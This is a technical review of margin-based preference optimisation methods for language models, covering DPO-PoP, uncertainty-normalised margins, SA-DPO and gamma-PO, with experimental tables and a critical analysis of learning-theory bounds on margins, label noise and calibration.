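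| | Implicit-reward accuracy | Win rate against DPO | AlpacaEval 2 | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 71.15 | | 11.7 | 0.30 |
| Fixed margin of 1 | 71.18 | 54.9 | 11.7 | 0.30 |
| Subtract score difference | 71.85 | 61.3 | 12.4 | 0.35 |
| Weight by score difference | 72.05 | 53.7 | 11.0 | 0.35 |
| DPO-PoP, iterative | 79.97 | 57.8 | 12.3 | 0.37 |
| DPO-PoP, random | 71.09 | 62.4 | 14.2 | 0.37 |

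The iterative variant's accuracy in ordering test pairs was almost nine percentage points higher than DPO's, but its answers won less often than the random variant's. It did better on pairs with small score differences and worse on pairs with large ones. The pattern was the same with Llama 3.1 8B, where the iterative variant had 82% accuracy and a 56% win rate, while the random variant had 71% accuracy and a 63% win rate.

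Training with a fixed margin of 1 left accuracy unchanged, but the resulting model won 54.9% of comparisons with DPO, even though a fixed margin doesn't reflect how strong each preference is. Subtracting the actual score differences did better still, but those differences may also have averaged more than 1. Testing a fixed margin equal to their average would have shown more clearly how much varying the margin from pair to pair helps.

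Models also seem to learn only a little about how large each margin should be, since the best method raised the correlation only from 0.30 to 0.37.

### Did the strength information help?

To test how much the comparisons contributed, Chittepu and colleagues reversed a random share of them. Reversing half leaves no information about which preference is stronger. The iterative variant's accuracy rose slightly when half were reversed, so its lead in accuracy probably comes from how it samples pairs, not from what it learns about strength. The team suggests that its sampling includes many more comparisons among weak preferences. Both variants' win rates and correlations with the score differences fell, which suggests that the strength information improved the generated answers.

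A second noise test makes this less certain. To imitate human error, the team reversed comparisons more often when the two preferences were close in strength. In the noisiest setting, a comparison between preferences whose score differences were two points apart kept its correct label 53% of the time. The random variant still beat DPO 59% of the time in that setting, compared with 56% in the mildest one. Chittepu and colleagues interpret this as robustness to noise, but it could also mean that much of the win rate never depended on accurate comparisons.

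DPO-PoP makes two comparisons per pair, so it takes twice as many training steps as one pass over the preference pairs. When the team gave the other methods a second pass, the win rate for subtraction fell from 61.3% to 56.1%, while the win rate for weighting rose from 53.7% to 59.5%. So which of the two works better depends on the number of steps. Neither reached the random variant's 62.4%, so extra steps alone do not explain its lead in the main experiment.

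The extra training steps may explain more of the random variant's lead on small data sets. With 7,500 preference pairs and four comparisons per pair, the random variant won 77% of the time, compared with 60% for subtraction. With one comparison per pair, and therefore the same number of steps as subtraction, it won only 57%. In the two-pass check, a second pass over the full data set lowered every baseline's accuracy, but a smaller data set might leave more room for improvement.

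Chittepu and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 compare preferences directly, using 5,000 pairs. Excluding ties, GPT-4.1 agreed with the order of the UltraFeedback score differences 75.4% of the time. The random variant won 62.2% of comparisons with DPO, while subtraction won 56.9%, but the random variant's implicit-reward accuracy was no better than DPO's. It again trained for nearly twice as many steps. No people compared preferences in this experiment, so it is still unknown whether human annotators would find this easier than giving ratings.

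### A separate scale for each prompt

People may disagree more about some prompts than others. A request for a poem leaves more room for taste than a request to multiply two numbers. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, combine a strength margin with a scale $q(x)$ for each prompt:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{UNM}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{m-s}{q(x)}\right)$$

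The annotators' rating sets the strength $s$ to 1, 2 or 3. The scale $q$ doesn't change the loss's target, $m=s$, but a larger $q$ makes the loss less sensitive to small departures from it. In a second version, $-\log\sigma(m/q-s)$, $q$ also changes the target. With $s=2$ and $q=2$, the implicit margin has to reach 4 instead of 2.

One pair per prompt is not enough to determine $q$. If $s=2$ and the value inside the sigmoid should be 1, then $m=3$ with $q=1$ fits, as do $m=4$ with $q=2$ and infinitely many other combinations. A second judgement of the same pair with a different strength could determine both $m$ and $q$. For example, if $(m-1)/q=2$ and $(m-3)/q=1$, then $q$ must be 2 and $m$ must be 5.

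Khorasani and colleagues prove that several comparisons determine the scale unless each response can be given a fixed number so that the differences between these numbers reproduce all the target margins. Suppose the targets are 1 for A over B, 1 for B over C and 2 for A over C. The numbers 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C reproduce all three, so the comparisons do not determine $q$. If all three targets were 1, no such numbers would exist and the comparisons would determine $q$. Even this result requires knowing the exact values inside the sigmoid, whereas a data set contains only labels.

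The condition rarely holds in practice. In the team's version of HelpSteer3, Nvidia's human preference dataset, only 12 of the 22,756 prompts meet it, excluding one record that compares a response with itself. Most of the prompts (22,112) have only one pair of responses.

Khorasani and colleagues therefore estimate the scale with a small neural network whose input is a numerical summary of the prompt, so that similar prompts get similar scales. They first train five pilot models, each on four fifths of the prompts, and measure each one's implicit margins on the remaining fifth. They then train the network to output the scales that minimise the loss on those margins. Each scale must lie between 0.5 and 2, and the geometric mean over the training prompts must be 1. Finally, they freeze the network and train the main model.

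A smaller $q$ lowers the loss when a pilot's margin is above the target, and a larger $q$ lowers it when the margin is below. The learned scale thus reflects how well the pilots met their targets, which could depend on disagreement among annotators, but also on task difficulty or variation in response length. The best-performing version, ULNM-DPO-WR, reduces the effect of length by dividing each response's log-ratio by its number of tokens.

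The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct after training on HelpSteer3. A Skywork reward model determined the win rates against DPO on two separate sets of HelpSteer3 prompts. For AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1 compared the answers with GPT-4 Turbo's, and the scores are corrected for length.

| | Win rate, 400 prompts | Win rate, 800 prompts | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0 | 50.0 | 16.4 |
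| Strength margin | 58.1 | 54.8 | 15.7 |
| ODPO | 55.5 | 52.8 | 17.3 |
| MMPO | 48.9 | 45.8 | 13.7 |
| SimPO | 61.0 | 58.9 | 15.3 |
| Strength margin and learned scale | 59.4 | 55.8 | 17.0 |
| Strength margin and length division | 62.0 | 56.6 | 17.8 |
| All three (ULNM-DPO-WR) | 68.0 | 65.3 | 21.6 |

Strength margins did little by themselves. On the 800 prompts, they raised the win rate to 54.8%, less than the 58.9% for SimPO, which uses no information about strength. They also lowered the AlpacaEval score slightly. With the smaller Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, their win rate on the same prompts was 50.6%.

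Most of the gain came when the learned scale was combined with length division. In a direct comparison on the 800 prompts, the full method beat the same method with $q$ fixed at 1 57.7% of the time (95% confidence interval 54.3% to 61.0%). No comparison in the table removes the strength margin from the full method, so it's unclear how much the strength ratings contribute to the best scores.

These results come from one training run per method, and the confidence intervals cover only the choice of test prompts. The method also requires a lot of extra training. The five 8B pilots took 1,133 updates in total, compared with 150 for the final model, although the team could reuse the pilots for several versions.

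An earlier version casts doubt on whether the scale measures uncertainty. Khorasani and colleagues trained a network to predict, from the prompt alone, how much annotators' ratings would vary on a pair. On new prompts, its predictions barely correlated with the actual variation (0.015). A 1B model trained with scales from this network still beat DPO on 56.0% of the 400 prompts. A scale can therefore improve training, at least by this measure, without identifying the prompts on which people disagree.

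### Semantic distance as a substitute for strength

For data without ratings, Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, suggest setting the target according to how much the responses differ. Their structure-aware DPO (SA-DPO) uses the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SA-DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(m-\tau\,\Delta(y_w,y_l)\big)$$

where $\Delta$ is a distance between the two responses and $\tau$ sets its weight. In the main experiments, $\Delta$ is one minus the cosine similarity of the responses' embeddings, which are vectors that represent their meaning. The paper also suggests edit distance for code, or the difference between a teacher reward model's scores. With that last choice, SA-DPO becomes a form of ODPO.

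Scaling the margin with the distance between two answers is meant to spare the model from separating near-synonyms as widely as very different answers. But distance is an imperfect guide to preference strength. "Take 5 mg" and "take 50 mg" are close in wording and probably in embedding space, but one could be fatal. Conversely, two completely different poems can be equally good.

Mohri and Zhong trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs and measured the percentage of test pairs each model ordered correctly, averaged over five runs. They set $\tau$ to about 3.4 so that SA-DPO's average target matched SimPO's fixed target of 0.7.

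| Test pairs | DPO | SimPO | SA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| More distant half | 76.6 | 78.0 | 79.0 |
| More similar half | 71.6 | 72.2 | 73.4 |
| Most similar fifth | 59.0 | 65.0 | 70.0 |

The gain is largest on the most similar pairs, which is consistent with the method's rationale. SA-DPO also scored highest on a second data set with Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, about two points above DPO. But matching SimPO's average target doesn't fully isolate the effect of distance, because SimPO also drops the reference policy and divides by length. DPO with a fixed target of 0.7 would have been a closer comparison. The evidence on generated answers is a 58.5% win rate against DPO on 200 prompts, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 52% to 65%.

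A separate test on synonyms is harder to interpret. Mohri and Zhong trained Llama 3 8B on 100 pairs of responses with nearly identical meaning. DPO's loss ended at 0.17 and SA-DPO's at 0.003, which they describe as DPO "stalling" while SA-DPO converges. These are values of different loss functions, so comparing them does not show which model handled the synonyms better. The implicit margins, which are easier to compare, were about 1.70 for DPO and 6.32 for SA-DPO. SA-DPO separated the synonyms much more widely, although it was meant to require less separation for such pairs.

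SA-DPO's targets are never negative, and DPO is the special case in which they are all zero. At any given margin, SA-DPO therefore pushes the margin up at least as strongly as DPO does, even for synonyms. Its targets can be lower only in comparison with a loss that has a fixed positive target, such as SimPO's.

The paper also argues from learning theory that some positive margin is necessary. This claim depends on assumptions about which models training can reach.

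### Adapting the margin without strength labels

Some methods set the target using only the model's current margin on a pair. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*, assume that a narrow margin is a sign of an ambiguous or mislabelled pair. Their method, $\gamma$-PO, gives such pairs a smaller target than pairs with a wide margin.

Before each update, $\gamma$-PO sets the targets $\gamma_i$ to minimise the total of $-\log\sigma(m_i-\gamma_i)$ plus a penalty for unequal targets. Raising a target increases the loss on that pair at a rate of $\sigma(\gamma_i-m_i)$. This rate is higher for narrow margins, so the total is lowest when the larger targets go to pairs that the model already separates well. Sun and colleagues show that the effect resembles applying more label smoothing to pairs with narrower margins. Label smoothing treats each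 label as if it had some chance of being wrong.

Adding $\gamma$-PO to SimPO raised the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 score of Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct from 34.1 to 39.0 and the Arena-Hard score of Mistral 7B Instruct from 20.7 to 22.9. When Khorasani and colleagues added it to DPO, the 8B model won 49.8% of comparisons with plain DPO on the 800 prompts, and the 1B model won 54.6%. But their tuned base target was only 0.02, so the loss was very close to DPO's.

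*AMaPO* does the opposite, giving large targets to pairs that the model orders wrongly and a target of zero to pairs that it orders correctly, so that training concentrates on the model's mistakes. This makes sense if most of the pairs that the model gets wrong have good labels but are difficult, whereas giving those pairs less weight, as $\gamma$-PO does, makes sense if most of them have bad labels. We cannot tell from the margin alone which is the case.

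### Errors in the strength labels

People's strength ratings contain useful information, in both HelpSteer3 and Llama 2's data. Khorasani and colleagues took HelpSteer3 pairs with at least three annotators, set aside one annotator's judgement and kept the cases in which the others agreed on the better response. That annotator agreed with the others 96.4% of the time when their average strength rating was between 1 and 1.5, and 100% of the time when it was 2.5 or more.

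However, the ratings only give an order, so they have to be converted to numbers before a loss can use them. Coding them as 1, 2 and 3 assumes that the step from slight to moderate is as large as the step from moderate to strong, which the agreement test can't confirm. The numbers also have to suit the scale of the implicit margin. Khorasani and colleagues used a $\beta$ of 0.05 for the versions without length division, so a rating of 3 set a target log-ratio gap of 60. DPO's ideal gap for an 80% majority is 27.7 at the same $\beta$.

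The harm done by a labelling error depends on the loss. Suppose that a model correctly favours one response by an implicit margin of 4, but the other is labelled as strongly preferred, with $s=3$ (the first row of the table of pushes above). Plain DPO pushes in the wrong direction with a weight of 0.98. Subtraction raises this only to 1.00, because the sigmoid is already close to its maximum, while weighting triples it to 2.95. Regression gives a push of 14, which grows without limit as the error gets larger.

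Regression is less affected by errors on near ties. If a reward model's small random error changes a score difference from 0.1 to -0.1, the regression target changes by only 0.2. If the same reward model supplied labels for DPO, the chosen and rejected responses would swap places, and DPO would train on the reversed pair as strongly as on a clear preference. Regression is more vulnerable to consistent errors, because the model learns them at their full size. If a reward model scores answers with bullet points 0.5 too high, regression at $\beta=0.1$ raises the probability ratio between an answer with bullet points and an equally good one without them to $e^5\approx 148$ times its value under the reference policy. Averaging the scores of several reward models reduces random errors but does not remove a bias that they all share.

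## What does learning theory say about margins and generalisation?

Learning theory offers guarantees about how accurately a trained model orders pairs of responses. Most cover only new pairs from the same source as the training data, which is the least demanding of the three tests of generalisation. None bounds the quality of the answers the model generates. The oldest results concern linear classifiers and are a large part of why researchers expected wide margins to help language models.

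### The classical bound for linear classifiers

A linear classifier can order preference pairs by weighing features such as length or the number of headings. Let $\psi$ be the features of the chosen response minus those of the rejected one, and let $w$ be the classifier's weights. The gap between the two scores is $w\cdot\psi$, and the classifier orders the pair correctly when this gap is positive. Suppose that $\psi$ has length at most $R$, that $w$ has length at most $\Lambda$, and that there are $n$ independent training pairs. For any margin $m$ fixed in advance, the following holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

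$$\text{error on new pairs}\;\le\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Phi_m(w\cdot\psi_i)+\frac{2\Lambda R}{m\sqrt{n}}+\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2/\delta)}{n}}$$

The function $\Phi_m$ is 1 for a misordered pair and 0 for a pair with a gap of at least $m$, and decreases linearly in between. This is the equal-margin case of a theorem that Chittepu and colleagues prove in an appendix.

With 10,000 training pairs, $R=\Lambda=1$ and every gap at least 0.1, the first term is zero, the second is 0.20 and the third is 0.03 for $\delta=0.05$. The classifier therefore puts at most 23% of new pairs in the wrong order. If every gap is at least 0.2, the limit drops to 13%. The number of features does not appear in the bound, so a classifier with millions of features can generalise from a modest amount of data if its margin is wide enough.

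The bound depends on $m$ only through the ratio $\Lambda/m$. Multiplying every weight by ten makes both the gaps and $\Lambda$ ten times as large, so neither the bound nor the order of any pair changes. The implicit margins in a training log are not divided by a comparable measure of scale, and they can be wider simply because $\beta$ is larger or the responses are longer. Chittepu and colleagues note that for a neural network, some measure of the network's complexity would have to replace $\Lambda$. For networks with billions of weights, measures based on the size of the weights usually give bounds too loose to be useful.

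### A separate margin for each pair

The general form of the theorem gives each training pair its own target margin $m_i$:

$$\text{error on new pairs}\;\le\;\frac{1}{n\log 2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\!\big(1+e^{-(w\cdot\psi_i-m_i)}\big)+\frac{2\Lambda R}{\sqrt{n}}\,S+\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2/\delta)}{n}}$$

$S$ is the square root of the average of $1/m_i^2$ over the training pairs. Raising a target lowers the middle term but raises the loss in the first term, so larger targets do not always improve the bound. A few small targets can increase the middle term substantially. For example, $S$ is 1 if every target is 1, but 3.3 if a tenth of the targets are 0.1 instead.

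Chittepu and colleagues use this bound to explain why the random variant of DPO-PoP produced better answers than the iterative one. The iterative variant trains on more weak preferences, which have small targets, so its bound is looser. But they offer the bound as intuition rather than a guarantee, because DPO-PoP violates the theorem's assumptions. The theorem requires a linear reward function and fixed, positive targets from independent examples. DPO-PoP trains a large network, its targets change during training and can be zero, and it uses the same preference in several comparisons.

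Even as intuition, the theorem fits Chittepu and colleagues' results poorly. It covers test pairs from the same distribution as the training pairs, and on such pairs the iterative variant was almost nine percentage points more accurate than the random one. The random variant did better on generated answers, which the theorem does not cover. Chittepu and colleagues suggest that the effect is weaker on the UltraFeedback test set because it resembles the training data, but the theorem assumes this resemblance.

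### What gradient descent does to the margin

Training data are called separable if some choice of weights orders every training pair correctly, in which case infinitely many choices do. A support vector machine finds the direction with the widest margin relative to the size of the weights. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry et al., 2018) proves that under gradient descent on the plain logistic loss, the weights grow without limit and their direction approaches that same one, even though the loss has no margin term.

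This happens because a pair's influence on training shrinks roughly as $e^{-\text{gap}}$. A pair with a gap of 5 has about 148 times the influence of a pair with a gap of 10. As the weights grow, the pairs with the smallest gaps dominate each step, and the direction of the weights slowly turns to favour them. After $t$ steps the weights have grown in proportion to $\log t$, and the error in their direction shrinks only as $1/\log t$. Halving the error left after a thousand steps can therefore take a million steps.

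For example, suppose two training pairs have $\psi_1=(3,0)$ and $\psi_2=(0,1)$. The table shows gradient descent on their total loss, starting from zero weights with very small steps.

| Training time | Smallest gap | Length of $w$ | Gap divided by length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just after the start | near 0 | near 0 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 5.1 | 0.90 |
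| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 14.8 | 0.93 |
| Limit | infinite | infinite | 0.95 |

Between times 100 and 1,000,000, the smallest gap triples but the ratio, which is what matters in the classical bound, barely changes.

Subtracting the same target $\gamma$ from every gap does not change the limit either. Once the gap $u$ is large, $\log(1+e^{-(u-\gamma)})$ is close to $e^{\gamma}e^{-u}$, so the target only multiplies the loss by a constant. Mohri and Zhong point out that for a purely exponential loss this is true at every gap, which makes the target useless. If a fixed target like SimPO's improves generalisation, it must do so earlier in training, before the gaps become large.

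The result of Soudry and colleagues has little bearing on a typical preference run, which makes a few passes over the data and stops while most pairs still have a good deal of influence. The first steps follow the average of the feature differences, which in the example gives a ratio of only 0.32. The theorem also assumes fixed features and plain gradient descent, but a large network's features change during training, and most developers use Adam. Human labels contain errors, so a model that separates every training pair has learned the errors too.

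### How margins grow in a short run

Im and Li (2024), in *On the Generalization of Preference Learning with DPO*, analysed the early part of training directly. Their theorems cover one-token responses and a model in which only the last layer learns. Let $g(x)$ be the hidden state that the model computes for prompt $x$. The implicit margin $m_j$ on pair $j$ then changes at a rate proportional to

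$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sigma(-m_i)\;s_{ij}\;g(x_i)\cdot g(x_j)$$

where the sum runs over all $N$ training pairs. The factor $s_{ij}$ is 2 if pairs $i$ and $j$ have the same chosen and rejected tokens, -2 if those tokens are swapped, and 0 if the pairs have no tokens in common. The formula also holds for a pair $j$ that is not in the training data, so it describes how a margin spreads to new prompts.

Suppose the model should answer "Yes" when asked whether it would say "I prefer to play it safe". Training on this example also widens the margin for "I would like stable, secure investments", because the two prompts have similar hidden states and the same preferred answer. But all the prompts have something in common, so training on "I enjoy taking large risks", where the preferred answer is "No", can narrow the margins for the first two statements.

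Im and Li assume that the prompts form $K$ pairs of tight clusters, one pair for each trait, such as risk aversion, with $Q$ training examples per cluster. If different traits interfere little enough, then with high probability every training pair has a positive implicit margin, between about 0.03 and 1.1, at a specific early time. The DPO loss on each pair is still at least 0.29 at that point. The share of misordered new pairs is at most

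$$2KQ^2e^{-Q^{1/4}/6}$$

This covers new pairs from the same clusters. Because the exponent contains only the fourth root of $Q$, the bound does not fall below 100% until each cluster has about 5.6 billion examples, even with a single trait. The paper also gives a tighter version, but the formula for how margins grow is probably more useful. It implies that margins grow at a rate proportional to $1/K$, so they grow more slowly when the data cover more traits. When Im and Li fine-tuned all the parameters of Llama 2 on statements about 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 traits, margins on both training and test statements grew more slowly with more traits.

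The guarantee requires only that the margins on training pairs be positive. For longer responses, Im and Li derive a similar growth formula with extra terms, but they don't derive a guarantee.

### Noisy labels

Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, extended this kind of analysis to wrong labels and to a family of losses that includes DPO, IPO and SLiC. There are now two groups of prompts with opposite preferences, and each group's hidden states cluster around a direction. A share $\varepsilon$ of the training labels is wrong. After a short enough run, the share of misordered new pairs is at most

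$$c\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{d\,k^2}{5(2+k)}\right)$$

where $c$ is a constant, $d$ is the dimension of the hidden state and $k$ measures how tightly each group clusters. (The paper writes $\gamma$ for $k$, which is unrelated to the target margin.) With Llama's dimension of 4,096, the exponential factor is 0.02 for $k=0.1$ and less than one in a million for $k=0.2$.

The noise rate does not appear in this formula, but the formula holds only up to a certain noise rate, which approaches 50% as the data set grows. The number of pairs needed grows at least in proportion to

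$$\frac{1}{k^2(1-2\varepsilon)^2}$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. By this measure, tolerating 40% wrong labels takes about 16 times as many pairs as tolerating 10%.

A short training run can tolerate many wrong labels because all pairs have about the same weight at the start, so each wrong label roughly cancels one correct label. If 20% of the labels are wrong, the average gradient is about 60% as strong as with clean labels, but it points in the same direction. Later in training, DPO gives more weight to pairs that the model still ranks contrary to their labels, and a growing share of these are mislabelled.

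To test the theory, Im and Li trained Llama 3.1 8B on statements about two traits and reversed between 0% and 50% of the labels. For "willingness to make acausal trades", the average hidden states of the two groups of statements were 18.3 apart, compared with only 5.1 for "desire to remove safety precautions". Under all three losses, test accuracy held up to a higher noise rate for the trait with the larger separation. The instruction-tuned version of the model separated both traits more clearly and was the most robust to label noise, while Llama 3.2 3B separated them least clearly and was the least robust.

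The theorem gives the same kind of guarantee for DPO, IPO and SLiC. In the short training runs it covers, none of them changes the margin enough for its target to matter much, so the result gives no reason to prefer one target margin over another.

### Can a low loss hide a wrong order?

Training minimises a smooth loss, such as the logistic loss, as a stand-in for the share of misordered pairs. Mohri and Zhong find that if every model in a class gives nearly tied scores to certain pairs, a model with nearly the lowest loss in the class need not order pairs nearly as well as the best one.

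No general formula can guarantee a small excess error from a small excess loss, and an example with one pair of responses proves this. Suppose that everyone prefers the same response, that $\beta$ is 1, and that no model in the class can separate the two responses by more than 0.01 in either direction. The best model has a loss of 0.688 and ranks the responses correctly. A model that ties them has a loss of 0.693, and the tie counts as an error. The losses differ by 0.005, but the error rates are 0% and 100%. Replacing 0.01 with a smaller positive number brings the losses as close together as one likes without changing the error rates.

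The theorem concerns excess loss, which is the loss above that of the best model in the class. The tied model's total loss is 0.69, far from zero. A pair with logistic loss below $\log 2$ must be ordered correctly, so an average loss of $L$ leaves at most a share $L/\log 2$ of pairs misordered. An average of 0.07 allows about 10%. The paper's abstract nevertheless states that minimising the loss to zero can leave the ranking error arbitrarily high. In a lay summary for ICML 2026, Mohri and Zhong also write that a model can appear perfect on the stand-in loss while ranking responses incorrectly. The theorem supports these statements only if "zero" and "perfect" refer to excess loss.

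A guarantee does exist if every model in the class must separate every pair by at least $\gamma$, in one direction or the other. Here $\gamma$ is a log-ratio gap:

$$\text{excess ranking error}\;\le\;\frac{\text{excess DPO loss}}{\beta\gamma}$$

When some model in the class is the best choice for every pair, the excess loss of another model limits how many more pairs it can misorder. At a gap of exactly $\gamma$, the loss is $\log(1+e^{\beta\gamma})$ for the wrong order and $\log(1+e^{-\beta\gamma})$ for the right order. The difference is $\beta\gamma$, so each error adds at least that much to the loss. With $\beta\gamma=2$ and an excess loss of 0.1, the model misorders at most five percentage points more pairs than the best model.

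Neural networks can hardly ever meet this condition. If a model prefers one response for one prompt and the other response for another prompt, and its scores change continuously as the first prompt turns into the second, the gap has to pass through zero on the way. Mohri and Zhong acknowledge this and put the target in the loss instead, by subtracting $\gamma$ from the gap. With $\beta=1$, this gives

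$$\text{ranking error}\;\le\;\frac{\text{average loss with target }\gamma}{\log(1+e^{\gamma})}$$

A larger target does not necessarily tighten this bound. If a model has a margin of 1.7 on every pair, like model A in the worked example, its true error is zero, but the bound is 24% with no target, 31% with a target of 1 and 40% with a target of 2. Raising the target tightens the bound only for pairs that the model gets wrong. If no model in the class can separate the near-tied pair by more than 0.01, the bound for that pair with a target of 1 is still 99%, even for the best model. Any benefit of a target must therefore come from how it changes the model during training, which these inequalities do not describe.

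The paper also states cases in which plain DPO needs no target. If there are finitely many pairs with consistent labels, and the model can order them all correctly and scale its scores freely, then driving the DPO loss to zero puts every pair in the right order. With 1,000 equally likely pairs, an average loss below about 0.0007 rules out any error. This result does not extend to pairs outside the finite set.

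Free scaling also lets a model meet any target without learning anything. If its smallest correct gap is 0.01 and the target is 1, multiplying every score by 1,000 meets the target and leaves the order unchanged. Mohri and Zhong say that language models can do this because their logits have no upper limit, but that is hard to reconcile with the negative theorem. If scores can grow freely and some model orders a pair correctly, scaling up its scores can separate the pair by any amount, so there is no pair that every model must nearly tie. The negative theorem therefore applies only where something limits the scores, such as weight decay, a short training run or a small number of trainable parameters.

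### The price of a target that is out of reach

When scores do have a limit, a large target has a cost. Suppose that no model in the class can separate a pair by more than $K$. If the target $\gamma$ is larger than $K$, even a model that orders everything correctly has some loss left, and the guarantee cannot fall below

$$\frac{\Phi(K-\gamma)}{\Phi(-\gamma)}$$

where $\Phi$ is the loss curve. Mohri and Zhong compare this floor for the logistic loss and for hinge losses raised to a power, $\max(0,1-u)^k$. The table gives the floor for $K=2$ and $\beta=1$.

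| Target $\gamma$ | Logistic (DPO) | Squared hinge | Cubic hinge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 33% | 11% | 4% |
| 4 | 53% | 36% | 22% |
| 8 | 75% | 60% | 47% |

Steeper losses have lower floors, which is the paper's argument for preferring the cubic hinge, and for preferring IPO's squared loss to DPO's loss. However, the floors are limits on the guarantee rather than predicted error rates, and they are lowest when there is no target margin.

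For the logistic loss, the paper also derives the target that gives the best guarantee:

$$\gamma^*\approx K+\frac{1}{\beta}\log\!\left(\frac{\epsilon}{\beta K}\right)$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the excess loss. With $K=10$, $\beta=1$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, the best target is about 5.4. Because $K$ is very large for a language model, Mohri and Zhong advise making the target as large as stable training allows. But their derivation holds $\epsilon$ fixed as the target changes. For a model with a margin of 1.7 on every pair, raising the target from 0 to 5.4 raises $\epsilon$ from about 0.17 to 3.7. The advice also conflicts with Meng and colleagues' experiment, in which SimPO's win rate rose and then fell as its target increased.

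Mohri and Zhong tested the ranking of losses on HH-RLHF. They used a target of 1 and trained a small number of added parameters for 550 steps, with five runs per loss. The final ranking accuracy was 71.6% for DPO, 94.5% for IPO and 99.7% for the cubic hinge. They do not state whether they measured accuracy on the training set or a test set.

These are almost certainly training accuracies. Im and Li's paper on noisy feedback cites an estimate that 25% to 30% of the labels in HH-RLHF are wrong. At that error rate, a model that always identified the better response would agree with only 70% to 75% of held-out labels, far below 99.7%. On training pairs, a model can reach 99.7% by memorising the wrong labels along with the right ones. If that happened, the experiment shows how closely each loss fits its training data, which is not one of the three tests of generalisation. DPO's 71.6% would be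 close to the score of a model that learned the correct preferences and ignored the wrong labels.

The cubic hinge may also have helped simply because it is steeper. At a gap of zero, with a target of 1 and $\beta=1$, its slope is -12, compared with -0.73 for the logistic loss. Unless the optimiser corrected for this, training with the cubic hinge began with steps about 16 times as large.

### A guarantee for plain DPO

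In October 2026, Wills and colleagues gave a guarantee for the logistic loss that involves no margin at all:

$$P^*-P(f)\;\le\;\sqrt{2\,\big(\mathcal{L}(f)-\mathcal{L}^*\big)}$$

Here $P(f)$ is the model's implicit-reward accuracy on new pairs from the same distribution, and $\mathcal{L}(f)$ is its average loss on them. $P^*$ and $\mathcal{L}^*$ are the best values that any function of a prompt and two responses could achieve. Statisticians call this a calibration inequality, and Wills and colleagues present it as a standard result applied to DPO.

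The proof works pair by pair. Suppose that people prefer $y_1$ with probability $\eta$ and that the model predicts $q$. The excess loss on the pair is the KL divergence between coin flips with probabilities $\eta$ and $q$. By Pinsker's inequality, $|\eta-q|$ is at most the square root of half the excess loss. The model loses accuracy only if $\eta$ and $q$ are on opposite sides of one half, and the loss of accuracy is then at most $2|\eta-q|$. Combining these two bounds and averaging over pairs proves the inequality.

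This result is consistent with Mohri and Zhong's because the two papers measure excess loss against different baselines. In the example of the near-tied pair, everyone prefers the same response, so an unrestricted function could reach a loss of zero. The tied model's excess loss is then 0.693, and the inequality allows it any error rate. Mohri and Zhong compare the tied model with the best model in a class that cannot separate the pair, which makes the excess only 0.005. Both theorems are correct, but the inequality weakens the claim that a positive target is necessary, since plain DPO already has a guarantee relative to the best possible predictor.

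In practice, a low loss is a weak guarantee of high accuracy. Suppose 75% of people prefer the same response in every pair. The lowest possible loss is then 0.562 and the highest possible accuracy is 75%. A loss of 0.57 guarantees an accuracy of at least 63%, but a loss of 0.60 guarantees only 48%, which is worse than guessing. Developers also do not know the lowest possible loss, because it depends on how much people disagree about each pair.

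### Preferences that no single score can represent

DPO's prediction for a pair is the difference between two implicit rewards, so it cannot reach the best possible loss for every pattern of preferences. Wills and colleagues give an exact test for when it can. Let $f(y_1,y_2)$ be the log-odds that people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$. A single score per response can reproduce the preferences if and only if

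$$f(y_1,y_2)+f(y_2,y_3)+f(y_3,y_1)=0$$

for every three responses to a prompt. Differences between scores always pass this test, because each score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign.

In the earlier example with answers P, Q and R, the log-odds were 1 for P over Q and 1 for Q over R, so a single score per answer required log-odds of 2 for P over R. If people choose P over R with log-odds of only 1, the sum is $1+1-1=1$ and no set of scores fits exactly. Scores of 2/3, 0 and -2/3 for P, Q and R come close, giving predictions of 66%, 66% and 79%. They put all three pairs in the right order, so the imperfect fit raises the loss without lowering accuracy.

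Circular preferences cause larger errors in a model that gives each response a single score. If people choose P over Q, Q over R and R over P, each 73% of the time, the three log-odds sum to about 3, but the score differences around a cycle must sum to 0. The loss is lowest when all three scores are equal, so the model predicts 50% for every pair.

To measure the overall failure, Wills and colleagues square the sum and average it over random triples of responses. They call this quantity the triangle-curl and prove that an arbitrarily large network can reduce the excess loss to at most one twenty-fourth of it. In the circular example, this bound is 0.083 and the lowest achievable excess loss is 0.074, if the random triples and pairs may repeat a response. If all the probabilities are bounded away from 0 and 1, the excess loss also has a lower bound proportional to the triangle-curl, so a larger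 network cannot remove it. A target margin cannot help either, because SimPO and IPO also compare two scores, and differences between scores pass the test whatever people prefer.

The paper leaves estimating triangle-curl from real data to future work. This estimate would require several comparisons per prompt, but nearly all prompts in Khorasani and colleagues' version of HelpSteer3 have only one pair.

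Limited data add a further cost. For a model that minimises the training loss on $n$ pairs, with every score between $-B$ and $B$, Wills and colleagues add a term for the network's complexity and another equal to

$$2\log(1+e^{2B})\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\alpha)}{2n}}$$

where $\alpha$ is the chance that the bound fails. With 60,000 pairs, $B=2$ and $\alpha=0.05$, this last term is about 0.045. Through the calibration inequality, it alone allows accuracy to fall 30 percentage points short of the best possible. If $B$ is 5, the shortfall can be 47 points, so allowing larger scores, and therefore wider margins, makes this guarantee weaker.

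## Do wider training margins give better results on new prompts?

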